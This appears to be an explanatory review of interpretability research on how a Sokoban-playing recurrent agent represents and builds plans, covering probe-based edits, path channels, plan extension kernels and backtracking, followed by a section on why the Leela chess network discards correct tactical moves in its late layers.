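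The decoded maps changed along with the behaviour. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a blog post about this work by the study's lead author, argues that the agent acts differently because the edits change its plan. Part of this evidence is circular, since adding a probe's vector to a square changes the probe's output there. But the edits touch only one square of the long route, so the arrows along the rest of it must come from the network's own processing. The network therefore seems to build a new route in response to the edit.

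### Changing the strength and number of edits

Bush and colleagues also multiplied the vectors by a strength factor and varied how many squares of the long route they marked, from none to three. Success fell if the factor was too small or too large. They suggest that weak edits hardly change the agent's map, while very strong ones push its activations into a range that never occurs in normal play. Marking more squares of the long route increased success when the edits were weak and reduced it when they were strong, which fits this explanation.

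When the researchers marked only the start of the long route and left out the "never" edits, the success rate fell for both types of level, but much more for Agent-Shortcut levels. They take this as a sign that the agent plans its own walking differently from box routes, relying more on which squares to avoid. The rules of the game may explain the difference more simply. An agent that has taken one step along the long path can still turn around and take the short one, while a box is harder to bring back because the agent has to walk around to its other side first.

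### Solving levels the agent would otherwise fail

The experiments above make the agent play worse. Since it may be easy to make a network do something inefficient, the researchers also tried to make the agent play better. They used 200 "Cutoff" levels, built like the earlier corridor levels. In these levels, pushing the nearby box onto the nearby target blocks the way. The agent solves none of them by default, but it solves the great majority if it gets enough thinking steps first.

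The researchers tried to produce the same improvement without any thinking steps. One edit marked the nearby box with an arrow pointing out of the way of the corridor. Another left the box unmarked and marked the target in the entrance with an arrow showing the agent stepping into the corridor. This arrow would normally appear in the decoded map only after the agent's planned path had grown backward from the far end to the entrance. A third combined the two. The researchers repeated the edits at every tick until the agent moved the nearby box.

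At suitable layers and strengths, these edits let the agent solve levels it would otherwise fail. The edit to the agent's path is the more informative of the two because it adds only the information that the agent will later need to walk through the entrance. It doesn't specify what to do with the box, so the network has to change its first push to fit. The path edit worked very well at layer 2, where the box edit did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, the box edit was much more successful than the path edit.

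Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its planned path and its planned pushes at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. If so, an arrow through the entrance would have to be present by layer 2 to affect the push, while layer 3 would still update the box routes. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't show how any such detection works. The network might predict that the corridor will be blocked, or it might use a much simpler rule that weakens any plan to leave a box on a square the agent is going to walk across.

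### Edits on ordinary hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the FAR.AI agent on ordinary levels from the hard set, where there is usually no convenient second route. They also changed the form of the edit. Adding a fixed vector can be too weak on one square and too strong on another, depending on what the memory already holds. They instead looked for the smallest change that would raise the label's score to a chosen level α. If h is the list of activations and p the probe's weights for the label, the edited activations are

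h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p).

The term h·p is the current score. If it is 5 and α is 30, the edit raises it by 25. If the score is already above 30, nothing changes. Moving along p is the shortest way to reach the required score, so the edit disturbs the other information in h as little as possible. For the direction probes, the researchers also set the scores of the other four labels to zero. They tried a range of values for α and chose 30 for box directions and 10 for agent directions.

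They also tested two probes that predict which box the agent will push next and which target it will fill next. The table shows how accurately each probe predicts this (its F1 score) and how often editing along its weights changed the agent's action as intended.

| Probe | F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
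| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average counts each edit separately. For the best case, the researchers tried all three alternative directions at a given moment and counted a success if any worked without causing an obvious deadlock, a position where a box is permanently stuck. They introduced the best-case measure because the agent seemed to follow box edits only when they did not lead to such a deadlock.

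The best-case figures should be higher than the averages simply because they allow three attempts instead of one. If each attempt at a box direction independently worked 49.3% of the time, at least one of three would work in 87% of cases. The same calculation for agent directions gives 20%, almost exactly the reported figure. So the rise from 49.3% to 82.5% does not by itself show that deadlocks explain the failures. The average is a better measure of how reliably a single edit works.

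Still, the gap between box directions and the other probes is large. The next-box probe predicts the future about as well as the agent-direction probe, but editing along its weights changed the agent's action in only about one case in 18. The probe may only be detecting a by-product of the box routes.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains the low figure for agent directions more specifically. It reports that the agent's planned movements affect its action only when it is not pushing a box, and that the tests did not exclude moments when it was pushing one. Editing individual channels reached 53.2% for agent movements in that analysis. The network therefore probably uses this information, and the probe's weights are a poor tool for changing it.

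### Why the two sets of results differ

The two groups' percentages measure different things, and neither set is a correction of the other.

| | Cambridge agent | FAR.AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Designed to have two workable routes | Ordinary levels from the hard set |
| Squares edited | The whole short route and the start of the long one | The square where the box or agent is now |
| Form of the edit | A fixed vector | The smallest change that reaches a chosen score |
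| Duration | Repeated over many steps | Tested one step at a time |
| Success | The agent solves the level by the long route | The agent's action changes as intended |

The Cambridge test has a stricter standard of success, since the agent has to complete an entire level in the intended way, but it is much easier in other respects. The long route always works, so the agent can follow the edit and still solve the level, and the repeated "never" edits stop it from changing back. On a hard level, by contrast, most alternatives to the agent's chosen push are probably mistakes, and a single edited square has to outweigh everything else the network has stored about the route.

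The type of level also explains most of the difference in results for agent directions, where one group reports up to 98.8% and the other 7.1%. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent chooses its path while walking towards the boxes, before it pushes anything, so its planned movements should matter there.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their edit as more precise and say they needed it to see any effect on hard levels. Their test is also more representative, with about 24,000 data points from standard levels. But it measures control over individual actions, and a plan should influence more than the next action. The designed levels are better evidence of this longer influence, because edits at a few squares changed the agent's whole subsequent route.

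### Resistance to bad edits and recovery afterwards

The agent does not follow every arrow an experimenter writes into its memory. Taufeeque and colleagues observed that their agent tends not to push a box against a wall if the box would later have to come away from the wall to reach its target. Once the edits stop, the agent also tends to abandon a poor plan, and in most cases it finds and follows a better one.

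Two simple levels illustrate when an edit's effect lasts. In one, a single box stands next to a target, and the agent can reach the box by two equally good paths. Without any edits, the agent takes three steps to the right, turns back and goes left. When the researchers marked either path during the first step, the agent followed that path without turning back. In the other level, which is almost empty, box-direction edits led the agent along a roundabout route for four steps. When the edits stopped at the fifth step, the agent switched to a shorter route. A brief edit can therefore settle a choice between equally good options, but the agent seems to need continued edits to keep following a worse one. This may be why the Cambridge edits were less successful without the repeated "never" marks.

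The network may be evaluating its plans. It may avoid the edited push because it predicts that the box would get stuck. When the edits stop, it may compare the imposed route with a better one and switch. A system that executed whatever route was in its memory would neither avoid the push nor switch routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues offer a different explanation, which doesn't assume that the network evaluated the quality of the new plan. They edited only the square where the box or agent currently was, so the surrounding squares still held arrows belonging to the original route. The edit may have failed because this contradictory information made the network malfunction. Recovery of the original route would also be unsurprising, since most of it was still in memory.

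This explanation fits the finding that marking more squares of the long route helped when the edits were weak. It is less convincing for the almost empty level, where the agent followed the imposed route for four steps and then took a path that suited its new position. The agent must have computed something new, but it need not have compared two plans. The network receives the current board at every step and may build a new route from it, overwriting the old one.

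For deadlocks, the two explanations are hard to separate even in principle. A push against the wall is bad because it conflicts with the later part of the route, where the box has to move away from the wall. A network could reject the push for that reason either by predicting its consequences or by applying a local rule that strengthens arrows that connect with their neighbours and weakens those that don't. Editing the whole route consistently would be a good test in other cases, but here no consistent route exists, because the box can't leave the wall.

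The interventions show that the map of arrows steers the agent, sometimes over an entire level, and that the network adjusts the rest of the map when an experimenter changes part of it. They provide much less evidence about how the network formed the original map. A network that recalled a complete route from experience and then followed it could respond to many of the same edits. The corridor levels are harder to explain that way, because there an arrow at the entrance changed what the agent did with a box on a different square. But a few well-chosen local rules could produce that adjustment without the network comparing plans.

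## The planning procedure in the Sokoban network's weights

If local rules build the map of arrows, researchers should be able to find those rules in the network's weights. The weights are the same on every level, whereas probes and edits give results for the levels tested. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the FAR.AI agent's weights produce its plans. A revised version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. Both versions call the result a partial reverse-engineering.

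### Which parts of the memory matter

Each layer of the DRC has a hidden state h and a cell state c, and each of these holds 32 numbers for every square. At every tick, the layer computes four more grids of the same size, called gates and labelled i, j, f and o. All four have the same form. For o, it is

o = tanh(W_e ∗ e + W₁ ∗ h_below + W₂ ∗ h_prev + b).

Here e is the encoded picture of the board, h_below is the hidden state of the layer below, h_prev is the layer's own hidden state from the previous tick, and b is a constant. For the first layer, h_below is the third layer's hidden state from the previous tick. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every square. The kernels W₁ and W₂ are 3×3, so a square's new value depends on the values at that square and its eight neighbours.

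The i gate also uses tanh, which gives values between −1 and 1. The j and f gates use the sigmoid function, which gives values between 0 and 1. The layer then updates its memory, multiplying the grids number by number:

c_new = f · c_old + i · j

h_new = o · tanh(c_new).

In most LSTMs, the cell state is the main long-term memory and f controls how much of it survives. To find out whether this holds for the DRC, the researchers replaced each component with its average value at the first tick of every step. The solve rate fell by only 2.66% for f and by 21.28% for c. When they did the same to i, j, o or h, the agent solved no levels at all. They therefore treat the first term of the cell update as a constant μ, which leaves

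h_new ≈ o · tanh(μ + i · j).

Information from earlier ticks still reaches the current one, mostly through W₂, which acts on the previous hidden state. The approximation is convenient, but the 21% drop means that the cell state matters on a fair number of levels.

Unlike in a standard LSTM, the o gate in this network can be negative, so the network can use it to turn a path's activation from positive to negative.

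### Path channels

The researchers inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state, 32 in each layer, and sorted them by what they seemed to represent. A path channel is active on the squares from which a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. For example, if a box-right channel is active on three squares in a row, the plan is to push a box right from each of them.

| Group | Channels | What they represent | Path channels? |
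|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes in one direction | Yes |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent's future steps in one direction | Yes |
| Combined path | 29 | Future movements in two or more directions | Yes |
| Grid next action | 4 | The next action, at the agent's square | No |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The next action, across the whole board | No |
| Entity | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | No |
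| No label | 21 | Unknown | No |

The patterns are harder to see in the raw activations than this table suggests, because most channels shift them a square or so away from the squares they refer to, and some channels mark a path with negative numbers. To correct for the displacement, the researchers tried 25 possible shifts for each channel and kept the one that best matched the board and the agent's later moves.

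On this account, the probes in the earlier studies were combining information from several path channels. A probe that gives each square one label cannot show that one box has to cross a square now and another has to cross it later in a different direction. The network represents these two moves in separate short-term and long-term channels. The short-term box channels predict pushes in the next ten steps with an AUC above 95%, and the long-term channels approach that figure for pushes further ahead. The AUC is the chance that a channel is more active on a random square where the push happens than on a random square where it does not.

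Suppose the first box will go right from a square and the second will later go down from it. Before the first push, a short-term right channel and a long-term down channel are both active at that square. The short-term right channel makes a large negative contribution to the j gate of the short-term down channel, which keeps that channel inactive. Once the first box has moved, the right channel turns off and its negative contribution disappears. The j gate can then rise, and the signal from the long-term down channel passes into the short-term down channel, mainly through the o gate. The map of arrows therefore contains some information about order, although it is not a timed list of actions.

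### Testing the labels

To find out where the network stores information from earlier steps, the researchers selectively erased its memory. They ran the network on the previous observation from a blank state, then replaced the activations of a chosen group of channels with the resulting ones. Those channels kept whatever the network could compute from that one observation but lost everything it had built up over a longer period.

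| Channels reset | Fall in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |

The second and third rows are the fair comparison because they have the same number of channels. Path channels clearly hold most of the information that the network needs to keep from one step to the next. The other channels can still be important despite their small effect in this test. For example, the network can restore the contents of a channel that marks the targets from a single observation of the board, so the test would hardly affect that channel. According to the researchers' informal notes, ablating one entity channel changed the result on 18 of 20 levels.

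They also edited the channels directly to test whether this could change the agent's action. The table compares the success rates with those for Taufeeque and colleagues' probes from the previous year.

| What the experimenter edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next action channels | 98.9% |
| Box-movement and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
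| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Activations, using the box-direction probe | 82.5% |
| Activations, using the agent-direction probe | 20.7% |

The probe figures are best-case ones, so the fair comparison for boxes is between 86.3% for editing channels and 82.5% for the probe, not the probe's average of 49.3%. That difference is under four percentage points, and the margins of error overlap. Editing channels has a much larger advantage for the agent's own movements.

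The near-perfect scores at the top are less impressive than they look, because those channels are almost at the network's output. The channels do help show how a plan becomes an action. The box-movement channels pass their routes to the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it. The agent-movement channels then extend their own paths to connect the agent to the box. The grid next action channels pick out the part of this path at the agent's current square, and the pooled channels spread the result over the whole board, where the network's final block reads it.

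Bush and colleagues suspected from their probes that their agent plans the boxes' routes first and its own path afterwards. The connections in the FAR.AI agent are arranged this way.

### How a path starts and grows

The first segments of a path come from the encoder, the part of the network that processes the picture of the board. The encoder has two convolutional layers with no nonlinear function between them, so the researchers could multiply its weights by the gates' weights to get a single 9×9 kernel from the picture to each gate of each channel.

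In a box-right channel, such a kernel activates squares a short distance to the right of a box, where the box would go if pushed right. It also activates squares to the left of a target, since a box that reaches the target by moving right must come from there. The other directions work the same way. The network therefore starts paths at both the boxes and the targets, before it has any information about whether those paths can meet.

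Other kernels, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, then make the segments longer. There are two types. Linear kernels extend a path in a straight line. If "right" is active on a square, a forward kernel activates "right" on the next square to the right, and a backward kernel activates it on the square to the left. Turn kernels connect channels for different directions. If "right" is active on a square, the kernel leading to the "up" channel activates "up" on the square to the right, where the box will arrive and could turn. It also activates "up" on the square below, because a box could have arrived by moving up from there.

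The linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so a path tends to continue straight until something stops it. This gives the network a simple order for trying routes without calculating which direction is more promising.

The claim that the network has learned a transition model, meaning a representation of how actions change the game, is based on these kernels. They encode the fact that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. But a push also requires the agent to reach the square behind the box, and the extension kernels alone do not check this. The revised abstract's description of the kernels as representing "part of a learned transition model" is therefore better than the unqualified "transition model" in the original title.

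In the drawings Bush and colleagues made from their probes, routes grew from boxes and targets in parallel. The network can do this without a central program directing the search because each kernel acts on every square at once, which lets several paths grow in the same tick.

### How paths stop and compete

Without a stopping mechanism, the extension kernels would carry a path past its end. When the researchers applied the right-extension kernels to a completed box-right path, activation spilled onto the squares of the box and the target. In the intact network, the encoder and the channels that mark targets make negative contributions on those squares, which cancel the spillover. Negative contributions also stop paths at walls.

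A similar mechanism removes the parts of a plan that the agent has already carried out. When the agent or a box moves, the encoder detects it in its new position and adds activation opposite in sign to the path's, which erases the move just made from the plan.

When several directions are active on the same square, the short-term box channels compete through a winner-takes-all mechanism. Each channel strengthens itself and weakens the channels for the other directions, so a small initial difference grows until only one direction remains active. The long-term channels do not take part, so they can keep a later push in memory while a different direction wins for the next push.

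These rules can be combined in a simplified formula. Let R(x,y) be the strength of the "right" arrow in column x and row y, and let U, D and L be the strengths of the other three arrows. After one update, the new strength is roughly

R′(x,y) = φ[ sR(x,y) + a(R(x−1,y) + R(x+1,y)) + bT(x,y) + E(x,y) − w(U(x,y) + D(x,y) + L(x,y)) ].

The first term is the channel's effect on itself, and the second extends straight paths from the neighbouring squares. T is the sum of the contributions from turns, with b smaller than a. E is the contribution from the board, positive near boxes and targets and negative at obstacles. The last term represents the competition between directions, and the function φ keeps the result within a fixed range. The real network spreads these operations over several gates and layers, and the formula leaves out the long-term channels, but it is enough to follow two of the researchers'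 examples.

### A level with two equal routes

In the first example, a target is below and to the right of a box. The box can reach it equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down.

By the second tick, the encoder has started both routes, and the down and right channels have similar activations on the box's square. The linear kernels then extend the segments, and the turn kernels connect them at the corners. Meanwhile, the two channels compete on the box's square. The down channel strengthens itself slightly more than the right channel does and dominates by the sixth tick. The route that starts to the right then fades.

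To test this explanation, the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active instead of the network settling on one. This is good evidence that these kernels are responsible for the choice.

It is weaker evidence that the network evaluates the routes. A small difference between learned weights breaks the tie in favor of "down", regardless of the merits of either route in this level. This is harmless when the routes are equally good, but testing whether the network evaluates routes would require one to be better.

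### Backing out of a dead end

The second example is a 20×20 level, much larger than the 10×10 boards the agent trained on. One path starts at the box and another grows backward from the target. The backward path soon reaches a junction, which the researchers call D1, where it can continue up or turn left. Because this path grows in reverse, these options correspond to the box moving down or right.

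The path continues up because the linear kernels are stronger than the turn kernels, and the box-down channel suppresses the box-right channel at D1. At D2 the path meets a wall, turns, and continues in the box-right channel. At D3 it meets another wall and can't continue.

The o gate of the box-right channel is strongly negative on the wall at D3, which makes the channel negative there. The extension kernels pass this negative value along the path just as they pass positive ones. In the formula, a negative R on one square lowers R on its neighbours at the next update. The negative activation travels from D3 back to D2 and weakens the box-down activation at D1. The box-right channel at D1 is then no longer suppressed, so a new path can grow from the junction. Four steps after the failed path reached D3, the new path had met the path from the box, completing the solution to the level.

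The researchers then made the activations at the walls near D3 positive by taking their absolute values. The network no longer backed out of the dead end, and its plan went straight through the wall.

The intervention might have blocked a backtracking mechanism, or it might only have removed the network's information that there was a wall. Any planner would make the same mistake without that information. The test therefore confirms that the negative value at the wall matters, but the evidence for backtracking comes mainly from how that value travels back along the path and from the kernels that carry it.

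The researchers repeated the intervention at points in 512 levels. It had the predicted effect in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term channels. Competition between directions may explain some of the difference, since it can also remove a path from the short-term channels. The negative activation does not seem to fully explain what happens in about half of the short-term cases.

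The DRC also backtracks differently from a textbook search program, which records the choices it has not yet tried and returns to one of them. In the DRC, the alternative at D1 reappears because the activation suppressing it has weakened, so the network needs no separate list of untried branches.

### Path activations compared with a value function

A search program needs a way to score its options. In reinforcement learning, a value function can do this by estimating the future reward from a given situation. The 2025 version of the study argues that the strength of the path activations serves a similar purpose. It relies on this claim when it calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself optimises for a goal.

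The network's procedure can reasonably be compared to a search program. Stronger paths survive and weaker ones disappear. Information about a dead end travels back along the path to the point where the network has to choose a direction, much as a search program passes a bad result back up its tree. If the strength of an arrow serves as its score, that may also explain why Taufeeque and colleagues found no separate record of each plan's value in their probing study.

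But these scores leave out route length. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so a good value function should give shorter routes higher values, yet the researchers found that the path activations don't represent length at all. The network usually takes the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner, and the winner-takes-all mechanism then suppresses the alternatives. In a level with one route of 7 squares and another of 13, the researchers made the agent take the longer one, which would reduce its reward by at least 0.6.

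The researchers think the value head probably estimates future reward by counting active squares in the path channels. If they are right, the estimate reflects path length but comes too late to affect the choice of route, because it depends on paths already in those channels.

The path activations are therefore closer to a measure of how coherent a route is than to an estimate of reward. A route's activations strengthen when it connects with other segments and weaken when it hits an obstacle. This is very useful in most Sokoban levels, since failing to solve the level is much worse than taking a few extra steps. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the mechanism "sort of a value function". The revised abstract does not mention a value function.

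The table compares the network with the four components that the researchers consider necessary for a search algorithm.

| Component of search | Closest equivalent in the network | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of states | Activations on each square | The network treats each box separately and has no single record of a future board |
| Transition model | Plan extension kernels | They cover how a box moves but not every condition for pushing it |
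| Rule for what to explore next | Stronger kernels for straight paths than for turns | Other influences on the order remain unexplained |
| Value function | Strength of path activations | It does not include the length of the route |

The first difference may matter most on difficult levels. A program that represents complete future boards can detect when moving one box opens or closes a route for another. The DRC has to handle such interactions through the way paths influence one another, which the published account explains in much less detail than the route of a single box.

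### Making paths reach further

The FAR.AI agent had failed on zig-zag levels of 16×16 and above, however much thinking time it had. The path channels suggest that it failed because activation weakens as a path gets longer, fading out after about 10 to 15 squares in a large level. If each square passed on 90% of the activation it received, for example, less than a fifth would remain after 16 squares. More thinking time would not help, because the later ticks would have almost no activation to extend. The network was trained on 10×10 boards, where stronger kernels would have helped little.

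The researchers tested this by multiplying the kernels W₁ and W₂ by a constant, a method they call weight steering. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25. It also solved a 40×40 version of the level with the dead end. The original network had solved the 20×20 version of that level but failed at 30×30 and 40×40.

The main text of the study's revised version gives the factor needed for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and includes an example in which 1.4 leaves the plan stuck in a loop. The appendix describes the experiments in more detail, so 1.2 is probably right.

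Stronger kernels let paths travel further but also make wrong paths harder to remove. In the loop example, the network could not undo its mistake, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically from step to step. On still larger levels, the paths faded again even with the stronger kernels. The network seems to need weights strong enough to carry a path across the board but weak enough for negative activation to cancel it.

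Weight steering is useful evidence because the researchers used their explanation of a failure to correct it without further training. However, it changes all the recurrent kernels together, so it doesn't test the roles of individual kernels. Multiplying only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. If those kernels alone extended plans, we might have expected that to be enough, so the remaining channels probably contribute something missing from the explanation.

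### Other training runs

Because a network can learn a different solution when training starts from different random weights, the researchers examined four more DRC(3,3) agents. Labelling every channel by hand would have taken too long, so they wrote a program that labelled any channel that predicted a type of movement with an AUC above 0.95.

| | Original agent | Four other agents |
|---|---|---|
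| Box-movement channels | 31 | 21 to 28 |
| Agent-movement channels | 7 | 6 to 8 |
| Short-term channels | 33 | 26 to 31 |
| Long-term channels | 5 | 2 to 5 |

All five agents had kernels that extended paths forward and backward, and most showed the clear winner-takes-all pattern. The solution therefore seems stable for this architecture and training method. The exact channel counts are less reliable, since the program found 31 box-movement channels in the original agent where the researchers had found 20 by hand. Its labels for box and agent channels had an F1 score of only 73.7% when compared with the researchers' labels.

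All five agents also share an architecture that favours this kind of solution, because convolution spreads information from neighbour to neighbour. Training determined what information is spread and how the paths compete.

The researchers also looked at when the competition appeared during training. They compared the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves with the average weight to the channels for other directions, using

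(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|).

A value of 1 means that each direction strengthens itself and suppresses the others. The measure was about −1 for the first 10 million training steps, but this means little because both weights were close to zero. It reached 1 by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. The weights kept growing afterwards, to about 0.5 for self-connections and 0.2 in magnitude for suppression.

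This timing fits the behavioural evidence. Most of the agent's benefit from extra thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps, so the basic mechanism for choosing between directions was in place before much of that benefit developed. The timing doesn't show that the mechanism caused the improvement.

### What the account leaves unexplained

The researchers could not find a clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. They are confident that these channels influence the agent's action only through the short-term path channels. One of their tables describes the 21 channels as not very useful, but the text describes them as sometimes important and notes that they seem to matter more on difficult levels. Of the 59 path channels, 29 combine several directions, so only 30 stand for a single movement such as "box right" or "agent up".

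Many of the labels also describe their channels loosely. The researchers used linear regression to predict each channel's activations from 17 features. Five described the current board, and the other 12 described the agent's next action and the future movements of the agent and the boxes. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

| Group | All features | Current board only |
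|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 66% | 21% |
| Agent movement | 51% | 13% |
| Combined path | 48% | 23% |
| Entity | 77% | 71% |
| No label | 40% | 16% |

Adding information about the future makes a large difference for the path channels, which supports the claim that they represent plans. But a correlation of 66% accounts for only about 44% of the variation in a channel, and one of 48% accounts for about 23%. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because the features record only what the agent eventually does. A channel that briefly represented a route the agent later abandoned would match poorly, even if it worked exactly as they describe. Still, the figures for the combined channels are not far above those for unlabeled channels.

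The clear patterns for extending paths come from averaging many kernels. Most of the individual kernels that connect box-down channels to one another did not show the ideal pattern when the researchers plotted them. The average can still describe their combined effect correctly, but the individual kernels probably have other functions too.

Some of the agent's behaviour has no explanation yet. It sometimes carries out part of the plan for one box, switches to another, and then returns to the first, which shortens its walk. The researchers do not know what determines when it switches. Paths also tend to grow towards boxes and targets rather than in every direction, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. A seemingly irrelevant change, such as moving the agent by one square or slightly altering the shape of an obstacle, sometimes leads the network to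 choose a different plan.

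## Correct chess moves that are computed and then discarded

In the FAR.AI agent, the plan for the boxes leads fairly directly to the next action. In Leela the connection is looser, because the network can rank the winning move first in a middle layer but rank another move first in its final output. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found many such cases by reading a policy from every layer. The latest version of the study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adds interventions to investigate why this happens.

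### Reading a policy from each layer

They used the logit lens, a method that the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. It applies a network's output head to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. This can work because each layer adds its results to a running total instead of replacing it, so the activations keep a roughly similar format across layers.

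Most recent language models leave this running total alone and normalise only the copy that each layer reads. Leela normalises the total itself, twice per layer:

h′ = LayerNorm(αh + Attention(h))

h_new = LayerNorm(αh′ + FeedForward(h′))

LayerNorm gives the 768 numbers for a square a standard mean and spread, then multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. The constant α, about 2.34, weights the running total more heavily than the new results. Passing the activations from layer 5 straight to the policy head would skip the rescaling that the later layers normally apply.

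Sandmann and colleagues therefore let the activations pass through the remaining layers but set every later attention and feed-forward output to zero. In the later normalisation layers, they kept the learned scales, recalculated the means and spreads, and removed the biases. Keeping the biases changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

The result is the policy Leela would produce if its remaining layers contributed nothing. It isn't a decision the network makes at that point, and it can miss information that a later layer would convert into a usable form. Researchers sometimes address this by training a separate decoder for each layer, but such a decoder learns to reproduce the final output, which would hide the disagreements with that output that matter here.

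### Playing strength by layer

The 15 layers are numbered 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the second to last. Sandmann and colleagues ran a tournament between the policies from all the layers, with 400 games per pairing.

| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
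| Full network | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly at first, hardly changes between layers 5 and 11, and then rises by more than 1,100 points over the last three layers. Bots playing these policies on Lichess showed the same general pattern, though they could play only against other bots.

The late rise in playing strength begins at the layer containing L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. This fits the idea that look-ahead starts to influence the policy there, but much else changes in the late layers. The last layer alone adds about 600 Elo points, enough for the final policy to score roughly 97% against the policy from layer 13.

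Playing strength increases steadily through the layers, but the ranking of moves changes greatly. In 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early layers' rankings correlated negatively with the final ranking. The correlation stayed low until about layer 12 and then rose sharply.

### Forgotten puzzles

A puzzle is "forgotten" if its solution is the top move at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In one example, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen. The three other queen captures all lose badly. The table shows the probability of each option in percent.

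| Policy read after | Queen takes on f1 | Other three queen captures | Queen retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Layer 6 | 47.9 | 43.9 | 0.0 |
| Layer 11 | 60.3 | 29.8 | 0.1 |
| Layer 12 | 88.3 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Layer 13 | 30.6 | 16.1 | 2.4 |
| Full network | 5.8 | 0.6 | 37.0 |

Leela's final choice is the retreat to c8, which leaves Black in a lost position.

To study many such cases, the researchers selected Lichess puzzles with filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, except that Leela had to get the first move wrong after ranking the correct one first at an earlier layer. Leela also had to favour each of the player's correct later moves, so it would probably complete the combination if someone else played the first move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The same procedure yielded 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

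These numbers don't show how common forgetting is, since the filters favour difficult tactics. A general set of 10,000 puzzles is a better guide. Leela solves 88.6% of them, and the published results imply that about 450 of its failures, or roughly two in five, are forgotten puzzles. Forgotten puzzles also appeared in four other Leela networks of various sizes, but the interventions used only one network.

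The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the 8,648 puzzles, meaning that the player's material balance falls below its starting level at some point. The solution's first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the puzzles, and Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

In 97.0% of the puzzles, the value head rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. This comparison requires playing each move and running the network again on the new position, so it doesn't show that the network had identified the correct move before choosing. At the puzzle position itself, the value head gives the player an average winning chance of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. The average rises to 75.6% once the correct move is on the board. The value head can therefore detect the win after the correct move has been played, but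 before then its low estimate is mostly consistent with the policy head's failure to find a win.

Discarded moves also differ in how narrowly and how late they lose first place. In one puzzle, a queen sacrifice that forces mate loses first place by 36.0% to 36.1%. The correct move still ranks first at layer 13 in only 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and in the rest it has already lost first place before the final layer.

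### Look-ahead in the puzzles Leela gets wrong

Leela might fail these puzzles because its look-ahead isn't working. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran Jenner and colleagues' three main analyses on the forgotten set.

Activation patching needed a different rule for choosing altered boards. The original rule required the correct move's probability to fall below 10%, but in forgotten puzzles it is often that low already. The new rule required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1. A drop of 1 lowers a 10% probability to about 4%. Excluding puzzles where the relevant squares overlapped left 5,597 for this test. As before, patching the target squares of the 1st move and of the 3rd and later moves had much larger effects than patching other squares.

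L12H12 gave a similar result. Zeroing the entry between the 3rd and 1st moves' target squares lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, this one entry mattered more than the head's other 4,095 entries combined. Two of the heads that Cruz identified, L12H17 and L13H3, behaved similarly, while L11H10 and L11H13 had no visible effect.

On the forgotten puzzles, probes predicted the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The researchers gave the probes the correct first move because Leela's own choice would have led to the wrong line. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap is probably because those positions are harder to predict.

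Leela's look-ahead therefore seems to work in many positions where it plays the wrong move.

### Late layers and safer moves

Sandmann and colleagues argue that Leela has learned a general preference for safe play, which overrides the tactical solution in the late layers. To measure such preferences, they used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, which score features such as king safety and threats. For each layer ℓ and concept c, they calculated

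Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)],

where s is the current position, s_m is the position after move m, and π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ's policy gives to that move. The result is the average change in the concept if a player chose moves according to that layer.

In ordinary positions from engine games, the early and middle layers tend to favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

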